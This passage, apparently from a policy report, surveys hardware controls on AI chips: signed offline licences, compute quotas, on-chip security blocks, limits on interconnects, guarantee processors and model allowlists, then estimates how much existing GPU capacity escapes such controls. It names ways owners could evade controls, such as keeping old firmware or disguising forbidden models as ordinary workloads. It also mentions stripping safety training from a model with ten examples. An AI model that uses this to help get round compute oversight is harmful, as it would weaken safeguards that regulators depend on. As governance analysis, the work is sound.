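3. After secure boot, the chip's firmware checks the signature against the regulator's public key. It also checks that the licence names this chip and has a higher serial number than any licence the chip has used before.
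4. The chip permanently records the serial number, so that nobody can use the licence twice, and adds the quota to its meter.
5. The meter counts down while the chip works. At zero, the chip stops and looks for another licence.

Petrie's chip does no work without a new licence. The RAND version would instead cut an unlicensed GPU to 1% of its normal performance, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 kinds of control.

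Either version would make a stolen chip much less useful within days, and a smuggler would have to lie to the regulator to keep one running. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips*, a policy proposal, suggests using licences to enforce export rules after a sale. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) would have chips deactivate in unauthorised places, but expects this only to reduce the number of smuggled chips that work. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) goes further and would use licences to pause AI development. If development became too dangerous, an authority could refuse renewals and halt work on chips that companies had already installed.

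None of these licences specifies a model, so a licensed user could run any model, as with NVIDIA's virtual-GPU licences. Petrie expected licensing to be simpler to build than NVIDIA's mining limiter because the firmware wouldn't have to distinguish between kinds of work. A regulator could make renewal depend on which models the owner runs, and Petrie and Aarne suggest withholding licences until auditors have evidence that the owner kept its promises. The evidence would have to come from another control, such as attested software that records the hash of each model.

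### The parts that exist and the parts that don't

Commercial licensing systems show that the basic idea works. Intel On Demand lets customers buy licences that unlock features of a processor, and NVIDIA's virtual-GPU software stops AI work after a day without a licence. But these systems mainly collect fees from business customers, who have more to lose from cheating than they would save. A licensing system for AI chips would have to withstand owners with much stronger reasons to get round it.

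| Part | On current chips | Missing or unproven |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check | Secure boot checks the vendor's firmware | A check on licences that an owner can't skip |
| Chip identity | Recent NVIDIA datacentre GPUs have unique keys | Protection against an owner who can open the chip |
| Usage meter | Counters for operations, memory transfers and energy | A meter the owner can't reset |
| Record of used licences | Some protected memory | Enough space for years of licences |
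| Clock | Counts of clock cycles | A real-time clock the owner can't slow down |
| Throttle | Secure boot can keep a chip from starting | A way to stop running work that an owner can't bypass |

Petrie infers from an NVIDIA product brief that the H100 has the most important security features, including a defence against old firmware, which needs protected memory to store the oldest permitted version. The brief doesn't specify how much of this memory is free, and Petrie guesses tens or hundreds of bits. If each licence permanently used up one bit, weekly licences for five years would need 260 bits. A chip with less space would need licences with larger quotas, so the regulator would take longer to cut it off.

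The meters are further from ready, because users can reset a GPU's existing counters and a secure meter must also keep its count through a power cut. O'Gara and colleagues explain that flash memory keeps its contents without power but is too slow, and wears out too quickly, to record every operation. They suggest saving the count about once an hour and adding a capacitor with enough charge to save the latest value if the power fails. Petrie's simpler solution is to discard the rest of the quota whenever the chip loses power, but an honest owner whose electricity failed halfway through a weekly licence would then need a new one.

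An owner could stockpile licences and use them after the regulator stopped issuing more. An expiry date would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock. O'Gara and colleagues warn that an owner might slow the clock by changing its temperature or interfering with its power supply. Petrie's licence has no expiry date. Instead, before issuing another licence, the regulator could demand an attested report that the chip had used its earlier ones.

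Chips already in use pose a separate problem because their owners would have to install the new firmware. Petrie suggests making the update a condition of the warranty or of easier approval for future chip exports, but an owner who wanted neither could keep the old firmware.

In 2024 Petrie estimated that a basic version would take three months to develop and a more robust one would take six. Two years later, Ansari judged hardware-enforced licensing plausible but found no working prototype. Ansari's survey covers published work and takes the more cautious view when sources disagree, so a chip company could have an unpublished prototype. Buyers can't yet get a GPU with a licensing system that has survived independent attack.

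### What a quota would limit

An H100 can do up to 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second. At 40% utilisation, a plausible figure for training, one chip does this much in a week of 604,800 seconds:

989 × 10<sup>12</sup> × 0.4 × 604,800 ≈ 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. One H100 does about 1/40,000 of that in a week, so about 4,200 of them could finish a training run of that size in ten weeks.

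Running a model takes far less computation. For each token, a language model does roughly two operations per weight, a multiplication and an addition, so a model with 70 billion weights needs about 1.4 × 10<sup>11</sup> operations per token. One chip's weekly total is enough for about 1.7 billion tokens, or more than five million phishing emails of 300 tokens each.

A regulator that wanted to prevent large training runs could issue smaller quotas.

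| Weekly quota per chip | Time for 4,200 H100s to do 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Tokens per chip per week, 70-billion-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| 2.4 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations | 10 weeks | 1.7 billion |
| 10% of that | 100 weeks | 170 million |
| 1% of that | 19 years | 17 million |

The smallest quota makes the training run infeasible but still allows 17 million tokens a week, or 28 tokens a second running continuously. This calculation somewhat overstates what an H100 can do. A 70-billion-weight model needs 140 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so someone would have to compress it or use two chips, and a chip generating text spends much of its time waiting for memory. But waiting doesn't use up a quota of operations, so slower generation makes the quota last longer.

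A quota measured in clock cycles is stricter because it also counts cycles when the chip is waiting. A quota of 1% of full-time use would let the chip run for about 100 minutes a week. Even at 100 tokens a second, it could generate 2,000 phishing emails in that time.

The RAND throttle has a similar gap. If an unlicensed H100 slowed to 1% of its normal speed in everything it did, including reading its memory, its memory speed would fall from 3.35 terabytes per second to about 34 gigabytes per second. The hobbyist's chat model, compressed to 4 gigabytes, could still produce about eight tokens a second, which is faster than most people read.

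Quotas also do little to prevent fine-tuning, which Ansari says typically takes less than 1% of the computing used for the original training. Removing a model's safety training can take far less. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten examples were enough to compromise it, at a cost of under $0.20.

A regulator could lower the quota enough to stop even small models, but this would also affect ordinary work. Ansari cites research by Puri, who found that limits low enough to block attacks by miniature AI systems would significantly disrupt many harmless academic and business uses. Quotas are therefore a reasonable way to slow large training runs, provided the regulator adds up the licences of everyone taking part, but they are poorly suited to stopping someone from running a particular model.

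### Thousands of locks on one chip

Firmware licensing has a single check, so an attacker who gets past it can use the whole chip. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, into each new chip. Each block controls a simple but essential operation, such as adding numbers or routing data.

A security block starts with no allowance when the power comes on. It generates a random number, which the owner passes to the licence issuer, and accepts only a licence signed for that number. The owner therefore can't reuse or stockpile licences. The block adds the licence's allowance to its counter, subtracts one for every operation it permits, and stops permitting operations at zero. When enough blocks stop, the chip's results become useless. To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without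 damaging the circuits beside them.

The main version of the design also avoids the weakness that TEE.fail exploited in Intel processors. The chip stores only the issuer's public key, so an attacker who opens it finds no secret they could use to sign a false licence.

Petrie estimates that each block would need fewer than 40,000 transistors, so ten thousand blocks would use about 0.5% of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari thinks this budget is tight because the blocks would also need circuits to detect voltage tampering and to hide their calculations from someone measuring the chip's power use. Even blocks twice as large would use only about 1% of the transistors. The bigger obstacle is time, since manufacturers would have to design the blocks into future chips.

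Petrie aims to prevent the unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips. The blocks would make it much harder to run anything on an unlicensed chip, but would not restrict which models run on a licensed one.

### Limits on connected chips

Training a frontier model requires thousands of chips that constantly exchange data, so some proposals restrict the connections between chips instead of the chips themselves. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In the first, chips are grouped into fixed sets, or pods, and can exchange data quickly within their pod but only slowly with chips outside it. In the second, each chip checks another chip's cryptographic identity before exchanging data with it, and connects to no more chips than a regulator has authorised. The regulator could raise this cap for a trusted developer.

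Blackwell GPUs already have some of the necessary hardware, since they can encrypt their NVLink traffic. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that whoever issues the decryption keys could control how many chips work together. Replacing broken chips is harder, especially in a fixed set, because a way to admit replacements is also a way to admit extra chips. Unlike with licences, attackers might need to compromise only a few chips, which could then pass data between pods that are supposed to be separate.

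Ansari describes one proposal that would limit traffic outside a pod to less than 1 gigabyte per second. During training, chips have to share their updates to the weights. For a model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each, one full set of updates is 140 gigabytes and would take at least 140 seconds to send at that speed. Exchanging updates after every step would make training impractically slow.

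But newer training methods exchange updates less often. Ansari cites INTELLECT-1, a model trained on scattered machines that synchronised only once every 38 minutes. If a 70-billion-weight model could be trained that way, a 140-second exchange would add only about 6% to the training time. Such methods have produced models with up to 10 billion weights, but it is unclear whether they can keep up with ordinary training at the frontier. Ansari found no published analysis of which speed limit would block frontier training without hurting other large-scale computing.

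A cap on connection speed between pods that was strict enough to ruin ordinary training would hardly slow down the running of a finished model. Eight H100s have 640 gigabytes of memory between them, so a small pod can hold a whole model with 250 billion weights at two bytes each. People could split a larger model between pods, with the first pod running the early layers and sending the intermediate result to the second. For a typical 70-billion-weight model, that result is about 16 kilobytes per token, which takes 16 microseconds to send at 1 gigabyte per second.

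### A separate processor that applies the rules

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, are more ambitious. The *flex HEGs memo* (2024) requires that nobody be able to bypass the check without destroying the device, and that decision-makers be able to change the rules without changing the hardware.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a design that seals the AI chip, its memory and a second, general-purpose processor inside a tamper-responding enclosure. This second processor, called the guarantee processor, sits between the AI chip and the outside world and can inspect the instructions and data that enter or leave, encrypt the results and sign statements about the work.

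The guarantee processor's firmware contains the rules. Depending on the arrangement, the chip's owner, a regulator or a group of governments could change them. The processor could also require a firmware update every three months and block the AI chip until one arrived. An authority that controlled the updates could stop the chip by withholding them, much as it could by withholding a licence.

Many of the suggested rules concern training. A device could require a licence for computations above a certain size, or stop a training run if the model scored too high on a test of dangerous abilities. Petrie and colleagues also propose controlled deployment, which comes closer to restricting particular models. A developer's devices would encrypt a finished model so that only certain other devices could decrypt it. A hospital with one of those devices could run the model privately, but couldn't copy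 the weights or remove the safeguards.

Controlled deployment, like a key server that releases weights only to attested machines, restricts where a developer's protected model can run. It defends better against someone who opens the hardware, but neither method restricts which other models a device can run.

Nobody has published a complete working device. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures an accelerator's power use from outside, but it doesn't refuse work. They think replacing the network interface controller, which links an accelerator to a network, is a promising way to add a guarantee processor without waiting for a new GPU. This suits training, which sends a lot of data between machines. But a small model can be loaded from the server's own disk, so the designers would have to route that connection through the guarantee processor too.

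Building the processor into new GPUs would be more secure but would take longer. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate one to four years to change the leading designs and another 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to replace older ones in frontier development. They wanted devices ready for large datacentres by 2027. That looks very unlikely, because in April 2026 Ansari still described flexHEGs as being at an early design stage.

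### What approving particular models would require

Of all these designs, flexHEGs come closest to a chip that could refuse an unauthorised model. The guarantee processor could see the weights arrive, hash them and compare the hash with an allowlist. The authority would face the usual problems of an allowlist, such as harmless variants that nobody has reviewed, and would also need several other things:

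- **Control over programs.** An owner could load an approved model, then feed in a forbidden model's weights as ordinary data and multiply them with a custom GPU kernel. The processor would have to check the program as well as the weights.
- **A rule for everything else.** Weather simulations and video games also multiply matrices. Either the authority approves those programs too, or people can disguise a model as one of them.
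- **Enough speed.** All the data entering the AI chip would have to pass through the guarantee processor. Ansari points out that no published study has measured how much this would slow the chip down.

Together, the first two would make the GPU as restricted as a games console, which might be acceptable for a datacentre that serves only a few large models.

Gomes suggests a compromise for open-weight models, in which chips would limit the computing power available to workloads without attestation, while software safeguards, institutions and the law would deal with other risks. Gomes lists these limits as a defence against people who remove a model's safety training by fine-tuning it. That defence looks doubtful, because the fine-tuning experiment needed only ten examples and $0.20. A cap could stop someone from serving a modified model to millions of people, but a person using it alone would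 probably stay under any cap that ordinary users could tolerate.

*Resourced Authority* (Chandra, Gujar and Ghalme, 2026) assumes the hardware exists and addresses who should issue the licences. In its mathematical model, the people affected by an AI agent vote with a special currency on how much computing it receives. To keep rich participants from dominating, the formula takes the square root of each contribution, adds the roots and squares the total. Five supporters who contribute 4 units each have a combined weight of (5 × √4)<sup>2</sup> = 100. One opponent who contributes 36 units has a weight of 36, so the supporters win although they spent less. The result becomes a signed licence with a computing budget, subject to a separate safety limit.

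This would let a community deny computing power to an agent it disliked, provided the operator ran the agent on licensed hardware and didn't use the budget for something else. Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic or irreversible harm from their model, and they don't solve the problem of an agent that manipulates the people voting on it.

### The dispute over kill switches

A chip that needs permission to work gives power to whoever grants it, and both NVIDIA and the Chinese government have objected to that. On 31 July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned NVIDIA to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a datacentre chip the company had designed for China to comply with US export limits. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features, and claims by American AI experts that the technology to track NVIDIA's chips and shut them down remotely was mature. It published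 no evidence that the H20 contained either technology.

NVIDIA denied that its chips have any back doors. In a company blog post on 5 August, its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that GPUs do not and should not have kill switches. He wrote that a built-in way to disable a chip would be a flaw that hackers and hostile governments could exploit and that the chip's owner couldn't remove. He rejected the comparison with remotely wiping a phone, because phone owners choose and control that feature. He also cited the Clipper chip, in which researchers found serious weaknesses.

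NVIDIA has a commercial interest in this argument, since foreign customers may avoid chips that the US government could switch off. But the risk he describes is real, and proponents of licensing devote much of their work to it.

The best reply to the charge that an offline licence is a kill switch is that it doesn't involve a remote off command, so a hacker couldn't shut down a fleet of chips by sending a false one. Buyers would also know about the licence when they bought the chip. Petrie chose a design that stops by default because a regulator can't reliably send a signal to a shielded chip with no internet connection. But if the issuer refuses to renew a licence, the effect on the owner is much the same as that of a kill switch.

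The issuer's secret key would also be a target. Anyone who stole it could sign unlimited licences, and anyone who destroyed every copy would eventually disable every chip that depended on it. Petrie recommends keeping backups in several places, using different keys for different batches of chips, and requiring several parties to sign. If two out of three regulators had to sign each licence, a thief would need two keys. But if two regulators refused to cooperate, or were offline at the same time, they could stop every chip.

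An ordinary outage could do similar damage. If the issuer's service failed for ten days, a hospital with weekly licences would lose the use of its GPUs, and perhaps of systems that doctors relied on. Petrie suggests licences that last long enough for engineers to restore communication, with satellite links or physically delivered storage devices as a backup. However, longer licences would also give anyone who stole a licensed chip more time to use it.

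Licensing could also enable surveillance, because an application might reveal who owns a chip, where it is and what it is for. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a government could use this information to control legitimate work, and that attackers would want to steal it. They suggest that chips could enforce rules locally instead of sending out information about their owners, and that vendors could publish the mechanism's design so that outsiders could look for back doors. They also suggest exempting gaming GPUs and other chips that people can't use for large-scale training. That would spare most of the public from monitoring, but it would leave gaming GPUs free to run many models that a government might want to forbid.

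Governments have their own reason to distrust the system, because the United States and a few allies dominate the design and manufacture of advanced chips and would be best placed to control the licences. Ansari contrasts this with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites with the consent of member states and can't switch off a reactor remotely. Petrie and colleagues propose letting a majority of an agreed group of governments control the rules. This would make abuse by one country harder, but Ansari rates joint cryptographic control of training runs as speculative, with no prototype and no settled answer to what happens when a government fails to respond.

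Representative Bill Foster, a physicist who designed chips before he entered politics, plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate advanced chips. He had already told Reuters in May 2025 that he planned legislation to track exported chips and to keep them from starting up without a proper export licence. The Chip Security Act included only the tracking requirement.

The new bill's details will determine which chips it covers, who issues the licences and what happens when one expires. If it follows his earlier plan, it would control who can use an exported chip but let licensed users choose which models to run. It would also take years to have much effect. If manufacturers began redesigning their chips at the start of 2027, Petrie and Aarne's estimate implies that the new chips would displace older ones in frontier development between late 2030 and late 2034.

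## The GPUs already sold and what they can run

Manufacturers keep selling chips without new protections while they design chips that have them, and the unprotected chips will work for years. The effect of a new control therefore depends on how quickly protected chips outnumber unprotected ones and on what people can still do with the unprotected ones.

### How many GPUs there are

The best public estimates for datacentres come from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends. It counts in H100-equivalents, weighting each chip by its peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic relative to an H100. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, according to its *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Chips take weeks or months to install, so perhaps 12 to 16 million were running.

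One chip can count as more or less than one H100-equivalent. An A100, the datacentre GPU that preceded the H100, counts as about a third of one, and Google's TPU v7 accelerator counts as about 2.3. *The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence* (Satariano, Mozur and colleagues) cites Epoch AI for a total of 20 million "AI chips", but that figure is probably in H100-equivalents. Epoch's quarterly estimates for individual products add up to about 3.6 million H100s and H200s sold by the end of 2024.

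Chip companies don't consistently publish their sales, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates them from revenue, prices and press reports. Most of its 90% confidence intervals run from about two-thirds of the central estimate to about 1.5 times that estimate. Epoch is most confident in its figures for NVIDIA's chips and least confident in those for Amazon's. It doesn't subtract retired chips, but expects them to make little difference because most of the stock is so new.

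Epoch leaves out gaming cards, and the evidence for those is much poorer. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* (2026) says that factories were making close to 100 million GPUs a year, mainly for games, before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. If production stayed at that level and people kept each GPU for five years, about 500 million would be in use. This estimate is accurate to an order of magnitude at best, and many of those GPUs have too little memory to run a useful language model. If only one in ten could run one, that would still be 50 million GPUs, mostly in homes.

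### How quickly new chips take over

The often-quoted figure that NVIDIA's total computing power doubles every ten months comes from data Epoch AI collected up to the end of 2024. Its newer figures suggest slightly faster growth. The latest, published in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* on 18 November 2026, shows total computing power growing 2.6 times in a year. A figure from 29 October measures the computing power sold each quarter, not the total in existence, but if sales keep growing at a steady rate, the total eventually grows at the same rate.

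| What Epoch measured | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power, NVIDIA chips | 2019 to 2024 | 2.3 times | 10 months |
| Total computing power, all major designers | From 2022, estimated in January 2026 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Total computing power, all major designers | Mid-2025 to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 9 months |
| Computing power sold each quarter | From 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |

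Suppose every chip sold from today had a new protection, nobody retired an old chip, and the total doubled every ten months. After *t* months, the chips sold before today would make up 2<sup>−*t*/10</sup> of the total, which is half after ten months and a quarter after twenty.

Their absolute capacity would stay the same. By the earlier calculation, 4,200 H100s can do 10<sup>25</sup> operations in ten weeks. The EU presumes that a model trained with more operations than that poses systemic risk. One per cent of the 20 million H100-equivalents could do about 47 training runs of that size at once, if their owners could connect them.

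NVIDIA's Ampere generation, which includes the A100, fell from 87% of the total computing power of NVIDIA chips at the end of 2022 to 21% at the end of 2024, according to Epoch AI. The combined computing power of Ampere chips still rose by about a tenth over those two years, because NVIDIA was selling them for part of that time.

A protection that needs new circuits can't be introduced immediately. NVIDIA doesn't publish its design schedules, but *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) cites sources that estimate a major change takes about three years from design to rollout. Chips without the protection would still be sold during that time.

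| Months from now | Total computing power (today = 1) | Unprotected share if protection starts now | Unprotected share if it starts in three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 10 | 2 | 50% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 25% | 100% |
| 36 | 12 | 8% | 100% |
| 46 | 24 | 4% | 50% |
| 56 | 49 | 2% | 25% |

The three-year delay leaves the world with 12 times as much unprotected computing power as it has today. So a government that wants a feature in future chips gains a lot by settling the design early, even if it hasn't yet decided whether to use the feature.

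Growth may not continue at this pace. Epoch AI expected spending on AI chips and datacentres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, and warns that rapid growth isn't guaranteed after that. If growth slowed, fewer unprotected chips would be sold before protected ones arrive, but the protected chips would take longer to outnumber them. If the total doubled only every two years, today's chips would still make up half of it after that time.

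### Updates for chips already sold

An update can reach old chips much sooner, but only if they already have the parts it needs.

| Protection | Can an update add it? | How an owner can decline |
|---|---|---|
| Model check in the driver | Yes, on cards that still get new drivers | Keep the old driver |
| Offline licence in signed firmware | Possibly, on the H100 and later datacentre GPUs | Keep the old firmware |
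| Attestation with a key fixed at manufacture | No, if the chip has no such key | Leave it unused |
| Encrypted NVLink | No; Blackwell has the hardware, but Hopper doesn't | Keep using Hopper |
| Tamper-proof meter, clock or security blocks | No | Keep or buy older chips |

NVIDIA supports confidential computing on the server edition of the RTX PRO 6000 but not on the workstation edition, so whether a GPU supports a security feature can depend on NVIDIA's product decisions as well as the chip's capabilities. NVIDIA might be able to extend some datacentre features to future gaming cards without a completely new design.

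Someone with a gaming card at home can decline an update with almost no downside. If they save a copy of today's driver, a program for running models and the model itself, these will keep working together offline. They would miss later bug fixes and eventually be unable to run new games and models that need a newer driver. Declining updates is riskier for a datacentre, because old firmware leaves known security holes open and may put vendor support at risk.

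Technicians could also add hardware to servers already in use. Petrie and Aarne suggest plugging a monitoring processor into a spare expansion slot. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read GPU memory directly, so this processor might be able to inspect a model's weights. However, the data would pass through several other components on the way, and a skilled operator might forge it. The current version of confidential computing also blocks this access, so NVIDIA might have to change it. Technicians could instead replace the small controller used to manage the server remotely.

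An owner can refuse the technician's visit or unplug the device later, so retrofitting would suit a company that wants to prove something to a regulator, or must do so to keep its licence. It would be impractical for gaming cards because technicians would have to visit 50 million homes.

In datacentres, ordinary replacement may do more than retrofitting to spread security features. The Blackwell generation of chips has encrypted NVLink and supports Fleet Intelligence's integrity check, but datacentres bought it for its speed. By mid-2026 it accounted for about half of all peak AI computing power, according to the Russian-language article *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), which summarises Epoch's data. Its share was about 73% when measured by how many AI agents the chips could serve at once.

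### What fits on a gaming card

Whether an old card can run a given model depends first on memory. Published model sizes usually give the number of parameters, which for this purpose are the same as weights. The memory they need, in gigabytes, is

billions of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

A model with 70 billion parameters needs 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits. In practice, 4-bit files are slightly bigger because they also store scaling factors, which the program uses to convert the rounded numbers back into approximate weights.

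The program also needs working memory, mostly for intermediate results that it saves for every token of the conversation. A typical 70-billion-parameter model saves about 0.33 megabytes per token. A conversation of 10,000 tokens takes another 3.3 gigabytes, and one of 100,000 tokens takes 33 gigabytes, nearly as much as the compressed model.

The table below leaves a fifth of the memory free for this purpose.

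| Hardware | Memory | Largest model at 16 bits | Largest model at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3060 gaming card | 12 GB | 5 billion parameters | 19 billion |
| RTX 4090 gaming card | 24 GB | 10 billion | 38 billion |
| RTX 5090 gaming card | 32 GB | 13 billion | 51 billion |
| Two RTX 5090s | 64 GB | 26 billion | 102 billion |
| Rubin datacentre GPU | 288 GB | 115 billion | 461 billion |

A 70-billion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter is slightly too large for an RTX 5090's memory. The owner could buy a second card, compress the model to 3 bits (about 26 gigabytes) and accept more errors, or keep some layers in the computer's main memory and wait longer for each word.

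Developers now release models with these owners in mind. Gomes points to Qwen3.5, a family of open-weight models from February 2026 whose smaller models came with official instructions and compressed versions for running them locally. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio let people run them without knowing how to program.

The most capable open-weight models are usually much bigger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* cites a May 2026 estimate by Jack Edwards and Luke Emberson that open models were four months behind the best closed ones. The gap was wider in cybersecurity. GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai, was the best open-weight model on the cyber index Epoch AI published in October, and scored about as well as the best closed models had six or seven months earlier.

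These gaps are between the best models of each kind, whatever hardware they need, so a model that fits on a gaming card will generally be further behind. Epoch used NVIDIA's GB300 to test its estimates of datacentre performance on Kimi K3, another leading open-weight model. Someone with a single RTX 5090 can legally download a model of that class but will probably have to rent or buy bigger hardware to run it at a useful speed.

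### Substitutes for an NVIDIA GPU

If only NVIDIA built a check into its chips, about a third of new computing power would lack it, based on figures for the last quarter of 2025 in Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*.

| Company | Computing power shipped, in H100-equivalents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA | 2,960,000 | 66% |
| Google | 976,000 | 22% |
| AMD | 226,000 | 5% |
| Amazon | 221,000 | 5% |
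| Huawei | 132,000 | 3% |

Google's share may have grown since then. Its supplier Broadcom shipped TPUs equivalent to about 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. Most TPUs and Amazon chips stay in datacentres whose owners can refuse a customer. AMD's GPUs are a closer substitute because anyone can buy them, and popular programs such as vLLM run on them too.

Chinese chips can't yet replace NVIDIA's on a large scale. Epoch AI researcher Venkat Somala estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as NVIDIA in 2026, and that without access to foreign memory chips, this could fall to about 1% by 2028 (Epoch AI, *Venkat Somala*). Huawei's datacentre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI datacentre (Epoch AI, *AI data centers*).

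China also has foreign chips, some of them smuggled, and rents computing power abroad. An estimate based on the supply of chips and cloud services put its total at about 2.7 million H100-equivalents, and ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* reached 2.8 million by adding up the work that Chinese companies do. The agreement is limited evidence for either figure, because the second estimate assumes that 20% of the chips are working at any time, within a plausible range of 10% to 30%. The total would be 5.6 million at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

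Even the low figure is plenty for running trained models. The 132,000 H100-equivalents that Huawei shipped in one quarter are a poor replacement for NVIDIA's output, but they could serve open-weight models to a very large number of people.

Someone who only wants to run a model may not need a separate GPU card. In some computers, the processor and graphics chip share one large pool of memory. NVIDIA's DGX Spark has 128 gigabytes, and in 2025 Apple introduced a desktop Mac with up to 512. Either can hold the 70-billion-parameter model at 4 bits. The drawback is speed, because generating each token requires reading almost all of the weights from memory. The DGX Spark reads about 273 gigabytes per second, so it can generate at most about eight tokens a second with a 35-gigabyte model.

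An ordinary desktop processor with memory that delivers 90 gigabytes per second is slower still. It could produce at most two or three tokens a second with that model, but up to about 22 with the hobbyist's 4-gigabyte chat model.

Many newer models use a mixture-of-experts design, which reads only some of the weights for each token. At 4 bits, a model with 100 billion parameters that uses 5 billion per token needs 50 gigabytes of memory but reads only about 2.5 gigabytes per token. The same desktop, given enough memory, could then produce up to 36 tokens a second. A check confined to GPUs would miss models running on ordinary processors, and extending it to those processors would mean regulating almost every computer.

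### Which chips matter most

One view is that old gaming cards are a distraction, because the most serious risks will come first from frontier models that need thousands of datacentre chips to train. This would make the problem much more manageable, since a few companies do most of this training and they buy new chips early. Their share of the world's computing power may also rise. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-equipped developers used less than half of the world's computing power at the end of 2025. In a deliberately simple projection, the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic grows from 20% to about 80% within five years.

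The opposing view is that small models on ordinary cards can already do harm. The self-spreading malware that Guan and colleagues built needed only one GPU for its reasoning, and writing a phishing email doesn't require the most capable model. Anyone with a model's weights can also cheaply remove its safety training.

Rules based on the amount of computation used in training also tend to miss these models. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens would take about 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, assuming about six operations per parameter per token. That is about 7% of the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

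So far there is little sign of a surge in harm to the public. Polls by Epoch AI and the survey company Ipsos in June and September 2026 found no detectable increase in the share of US adults who had experienced a cyber incident. But two polls three months apart could easily miss a small rise, and they didn't measure attacks on companies.

Both views are right about different harms. Controls on frontier training belong in new datacentre chips. But a control on future chips would do almost nothing to prevent AI-assisted phishing or simple malware, because people already have the necessary hardware at home.

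The harder cases are open-weight models that are too big for a gaming card but fit on one server. A server with eight H100s has 640 gigabytes of GPU memory, enough for a model with a trillion parameters at 4 bits each. The 3.6 million H100s and H200s that NVIDIA had sold by the end of 2024 would fill 450,000 eight-GPU servers. As datacentres replace these servers with faster machines, some will probably be sold second-hand, and a buyer could use one to run a model that was close to the frontier only months earlier. Governments that want any control over these servers will have to arrange it with the current owners before the machines are resold.
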